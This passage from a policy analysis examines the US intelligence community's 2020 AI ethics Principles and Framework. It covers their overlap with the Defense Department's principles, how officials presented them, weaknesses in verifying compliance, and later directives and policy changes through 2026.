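ODNI most likely had its own project under way, followed the Department's closely, and adjusted its text to agree with the Department's where the subjects overlapped. The structure of the list and its stress on law, objectivity and the public seem to be the intelligence agencies' own. An ODNI draft from before October 2019 would test this account, but none is public.

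### Agencies that belong to both

Eight agencies, including NGA, were in both the Department and the IC in 2020, so they come under both sets of principles. In a 2021 memorandum, the Department reaffirmed its five principles and applied them to all of its AI capabilities "of any scale", with no exception for intelligence. ODNI wrote its six Principles for the whole IC.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to all the agencies, defines more precisely which AI ODNI's principles cover. It requires safeguards that include adherence to the Principles and the Framework or their successors. It exempts AI that an agency gets from its parent department, but only if the agency neither uses it for intelligence nor hosts it on IC networks. An NGA model that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers would come under both codes, while a Pentagon-supplied tool for processing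 travel claims on a Pentagon network would normally come under the Department's alone. ODNI included no rule for conflicts between the codes, though it told the IC's chief AI officer to try to consolidate AI work with the Department. Both codes are so general that an agency can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one.

Officials at these agencies have tended to mention the Department. Ramesh Menon, chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in December 2023 that his agency wanted to comply with the Department's principles, according to Breaking Defense (2023). He had attended ODNI's first meeting of the agencies' chief AI officers the week before. When DefenseScoop asked NGA's Mark Munsell in 2024 why the agency had set up an AI assurance team, he cited the White House and the Department. These two remarks to reporters are weak evidence, and both predate the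 2025 directive.

### The Department's principles in 2026

The five principles still stand, but the Department has changed the policy around them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed them in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Department applies them through an approach called Responsible AI, for which it set out 64 lines of work in 2022. That year it also closed JAIC and gave its work to a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The officer reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Department moved the post under the official in charge of research and engineering.

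The Department's January 2026 AI strategy put speed first. It also specified that Responsible AI means using models without usage-policy constraints that could limit lawful military applications. The five principles do not mention such constraints, so the strategy does not contradict them. But "responsible" had referred to judgment and care by the people using AI, and the Department now also uses it to describe removing a restriction on those people.

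GAO found problems with staffing and coordination and recommended that the Department address both. The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorised positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Department reported 378 uses of AI that month. Officials said the Department's AI projects did not always closely follow its guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

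GAO also asked 10 parts of the Department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets of Responsible AI. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects cannot show how common this is among 378. A project may also follow a principle that nobody wrote into its requirements, though its team then has little reason to test whether it does.

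## The release in July 2020 and the purposes officials gave

Huebner previewed the Principles on 4 March 2020, more than four months before ODNI published them. Press accounts did not list them, but several of the final headings are recognisable in the coverage. C4ISRNET quoted Huebner as saying that the agencies needed "transparency and accountability" and that their AI had to be "secure and resilient", and Federal News Network reported that the principles would take a "human-centered approach". ODNI had therefore probably settled much of the list by March.

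On 23 July ODNI published both documents with a press release, and Huebner and Souleles took reporters' questions by telephone. In the release, Ratcliffe said the agencies could not develop and use technology "without recognizing and acting on its ethical implications". A day earlier, perhaps by coincidence, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had published its own recommended practices for national security agencies, *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The commission was a federal advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense.

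Officials presented the documents as a starting point. Breaking Defense described the Principles as "Version 1.0", although only the Framework carries that label. Huebner told reporters to expect further versions of the Framework as the agencies learned more about their uses of AI, according to C4ISRNET. He also said ODNI was "absolutely welcoming public comment", which people could send through intel.gov.

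### The stated purpose and its legal force

ODNI wrote the Principles to guide staff on "whether and how to develop and use AI". The word "whether" means a team can follow the Principles by deciding not to build a tool.

The Principles change no existing law, order or policy, so enforcement stayed the same. If an agency used AI to search communications it had no authority to search, it would be breaking the law, and courts, inspectors general and Congress could respond as they could have before July 2020. An agency that neglected to check a translation tool for bias, however, would usually have broken no law. ODNI set no penalty or deadline in the Principles for such a failure, and named no office to investigate it.

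The Principles could still have some effect there. An inspector general could use them as a standard when criticising the agency, and a data scientist could cite them to a manager who wanted to skip a test. But both would rely on persuasion, at least until Congress and ODNI gave the Principles more legal weight.

### The purposes officials added

Huebner told reporters that ODNI wanted to keep the agencies' use of AI within "all limits on the authorities" that the American people had granted them, FedScoop reported. He also said that the IC had as strong a case as anyone for AI that could resist attack and for results that policymakers could understand and act on. He had made the point about results in March.

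Huebner denied that ethics would get in the way of the mission. According to Breaking Defense, he said the Principles would help the agencies provide the "unbiased, objective and actionable intelligence" that policymakers needed. His claim is largely right about accuracy, since a voice-to-text tool that transcribes one dialect poorly is both unfair to its speakers and less useful to the agency. The claim is less convincing about privacy. Suppose an agency could make the tool more accurate by training it on Americans' phone calls, but might have no right to use the calls that way. Obeying the law would then leave the agency with a less accurate tool, and the reason to obey would have to be that the limits matter in themselves. Officials may have stressed the benefits to the mission because their audience included the staff who would have to do the extra work.

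Breaking Defense also reported that ODNI intended the Principles to help agencies work with the private companies that would build much of their AI. Souleles named problems both sides shared, such as cybersecurity, foreign influence operations and identifying people who want to do harm. Defense One quoted him as saying that the world's largest online retailer also had to work out who was attacking its networks and customers. But the Principles set no requirements for companies and mention the private sector only as a source of research and good practice. Vendors would have learned more from the Framework, which shows what a careful buyer might ask.

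### Counting aircraft

Souleles's example of the aircraft on a runway showed most clearly where officials wanted human judgment to remain. Software could count the aircraft but not explain them. In the fullest version, which Federal News Network printed, he expressed "pretty high confidence" in the count but left the explanation to an analyst "who writes intelligence to be read by others".

According to Defense One, Souleles said the armed forces might need AI to identify incoming fire faster than a person could, but the intelligence agencies could not hand over their decisions to AI.

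Counting and explaining are harder to separate than the example suggests. Suppose 40 aircraft stand on the runway every day, and the program detects each with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, and makes no false detections. It will count 38 on average, but about one time in five its count will fall by two or more from one day to the next, although no aircraft has moved. Before trying to explain such a fall, an analyst needs to know how often the program misses an aircraft, to judge whether there are really fewer. Souleles would probably have agreed, since he told reporters that AI produces probabilistic results and "doesn't give you a yes or no".

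His reason for keeping people in charge, the limits of the technology in 2020, also weakens as machines improve. Responsibility is a more durable reason, because someone has to answer for a judgment that may lead to an arrest or a military strike, however good the software is. ODNI came closer to this reason in its 2025 directive on AI, Directive 505, which made staff "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI.

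### Who would check

Reporters asked how ODNI would verify that the agencies were following the two documents. Huebner pointed to documentation, according to C4ISRNET. The Framework tells staff to record a tool's intended use, design, limitations and data, and how it changes over time. Agency lawyers, inspectors general, and privacy and civil liberties officers could then consult those records.

Oversight requires good records. An inspector general investigating a wrongful watchlisting two years later can do little without knowing which version of a model the agency used and what data it was trained on. Inspectors general, unlike outside critics, have access to classified programmes.

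When Huebner was asked what ODNI would do, he described only what other people could do. He did not commit anyone to reading the records, or even to checking a sample of them each year. The teams being checked would write the records, and a team that ignored the Framework might leave nothing to read. The readers he named are also not equally independent, since an agency's lawyers advise it while its inspector general can investigate it.

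### Secrecy

Officials accepted that much of the agencies' work with AI would stay classified. "We definitely want to apply this framework to some very highly classified work," Huebner said, according to FedScoop. He added that ODNI wanted to be transparent where it could, and promised to talk in general terms and look for examples the agencies could discuss publicly. He mentioned voice-to-text software, and Defense One reported translation of openly available material as another possibility.

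Such examples can show outsiders how the questions work and may help a university or company suggest better ones. They are poor evidence of how the agencies behave, because ODNI would choose examples that are harmless to disclose. A program that searches intercepted messages for suspects raises far more civil liberties problems than software that translates foreign newspapers, and is much less likely to become a public example.

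Breaking Defense was sceptical for a related reason. It expected most of the public examples to come from private business, and wrote that readers might find this "either reassuring or ominous", depending on how they felt about companies' use of personal data. ODNI could have gone further without exposing sources or methods, for instance by promising to publish how many AI projects the agencies had changed or abandoned after working through the Framework. A total for the whole IC would reveal little to an adversary, but it would show whether the Framework's questions ever changed a decision.

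### How people received the Principles

The press coverage was mostly factual and mild. FedScoop remarked that none of the principles was unexpected, as Huebner had predicted in March. C4ISRNET noted that compliance would be hard to verify across so many agencies. Defense One wrote that the release came amid growing public worry about AI, and mentioned that several cities had banned facial recognition.

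In the *Upholding Democratic Values* chapter of the NSCAI's 2021 final report, the commissioners called ODNI's guidance "an encouraging step" because it strongly emphasised Americans' privacy and civil liberties. They warned that it would be important to ensure that procedures for minimising, retaining and searching data were "adequate and rigorously enforced". Those procedures are mainly the older rules on how agencies handle information about Americans, so the commissioners were in effect saying that the new ethics guidance depended on existing law.

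They were also judging the text of the Principles, not the results. According to a footnote, they last consulted the Principles online on 11 January 2021, less than six months after the release. In the same chapter they recommended more public transparency about the government's use of AI, stronger oversight, and better ways to seek redress, so they evidently did not think ODNI's guidance was sufficient.

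Congress wrote the Principles into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, the Director must ensure that the IC's policies on AI are consistent with the Principles and the Framework, "or any successor guidance". The Director can therefore change the standard by issuing new guidance, but cannot ignore it. The requirement applies to those policies, not directly to teams building AI tools.

### New versions, use cases and comments

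Officials promised updates, use cases and a chance for the public to comment. Six years later, the public record contains little sign of any of them.

The Principles on the agencies' own website still have their 2020 wording, and ODNI still opens the Framework there with the statement that it is not a checklist. The visible change is to the titles. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The heading of the IC's list of guidance has changed from "U.S. Intelligence Community's AI Ethics" to "U.S. Intelligence Community's SI Ethics", and the list includes "Principles of Super Intelligence Ethics". Other agencies have been slower to adopt the term, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes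 confusion among federal agencies*.

None of the four documents on the same list is a collection of use cases. ODNI may have circulated some inside the agencies, where they would be more useful to staff, but that would not keep the promise to inform the public debate. ODNI's article for the release called the Framework "a living document" and said the office was "eager" for feedback. ODNI does not appear to have published any comments or a response to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone sent feedback or whether it led to changes.

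The lack of a second version is not necessarily a failure. General principles should not need rewriting every time the technology changes, which is one advantage they have over detailed rules. This defense is weaker for the Framework, which Huebner had expected to revise. ODNI wrote the Framework's questions before generative AI came into wide use, and the agencies addressed the newer models in separate interim guidance.

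### From guidance to binding rules

ODNI did much more to turn the guidance into rules. The Washington Times (2024) reported in August that the IC was preparing its first directive on AI. John Beieler, the IC's chief AI officer, said it would require agencies to have robust testing and documentation and to protect civil liberties. He wanted it to last regardless of who won that year's presidential election.

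In a 2023 amendment, Congress gave the Director until December 2024 to establish policies on monitoring, auditing and documenting AI models, according to the legislative history in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. Director Avril Haines signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, almost four weeks late and three days before the change of administration.

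The directive requires agencies to follow the Principles and the Framework. It also includes much of what was missing from Huebner's answer on verification. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, enter each model in a registry, and tell users how to report concerns. They must also have a process for approving the reuse of a tool, since reuse was the problem that worried Huebner most in March 2020. ODNI's civil liberties officer must report to the Director on AI oversight at least once a year.

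Agencies still do much of this checking themselves. They audit themselves, and they may waive the minimum practices for managing risk as long as they report each waiver to the IC's chief AI officer, normally within three days. The civil liberties officer's report goes to the Director and does not have to be published. Even so, a directive has required agencies to follow the Principles since 2025, whereas following them was only a norm in 2021 and neither a norm nor a requirement in 2019.

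### The Principles under the second Trump administration

Beieler's hope for the directive has partly come true. The Trump administration kept it, with technical amendments to reflect the president's orders of January 2025, and it appears in a 2026 copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". President Biden had issued Memorandum 25 in October 2024 with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for risky ones. Directive 505 requires agencies to base their impact assessments and risk management on those two documents, so parts of the directive now refer to rules that President Trump has withdrawn. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and told agencies to update their own rules afterwards.

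The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum requires AI to be consistent with civil liberties but gives agencies little idea of how to achieve this. It also criticised the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. ODNI's 2020 principle on human judgment refers more broadly to the rights of "individuals".

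The Principles are very probably still in force. Trump did not name them, and they predate Biden's memorandum by more than four years, so they are unlikely to count as guidance associated with it. A president cannot repeal the statute that refers to them, and Congress left the reference in place when it amended that statute in December 2025.

The websites are weaker evidence of whether the Principles remain in force. ODNI's old page for the Principles carries a notice that the site "has been archived", but this evidently applies to the whole old site and does not signal a withdrawal, because the same notice appears above ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025), a press release praising the then Director, Tulsi Gabbard. The IC's current list of guidance is little evidence that the Principles remain in force, because it still includes the framework that Trump rescinded.

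ODNI may yet replace the Principles. *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (Defense One, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the office was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other technology. It is unclear whether these will count as "successor guidance". Ratcliffe, who approved the Principles in 2020 and now directs the CIA, said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology, according to *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

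CLPT has also survived, at least formally. ODNI's new website lists the office, and a Director cannot abolish the post of its head alone because Congress created it by statute. But ODNI had slightly under 2,000 employees when Trump returned to office and around 1,500 by August 2025, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). That month ODNI (2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent in total. It does not seem to have published CLPT's share of the cuts, so it is unclear how many people are left to read the records that Huebner said would make oversight possible.
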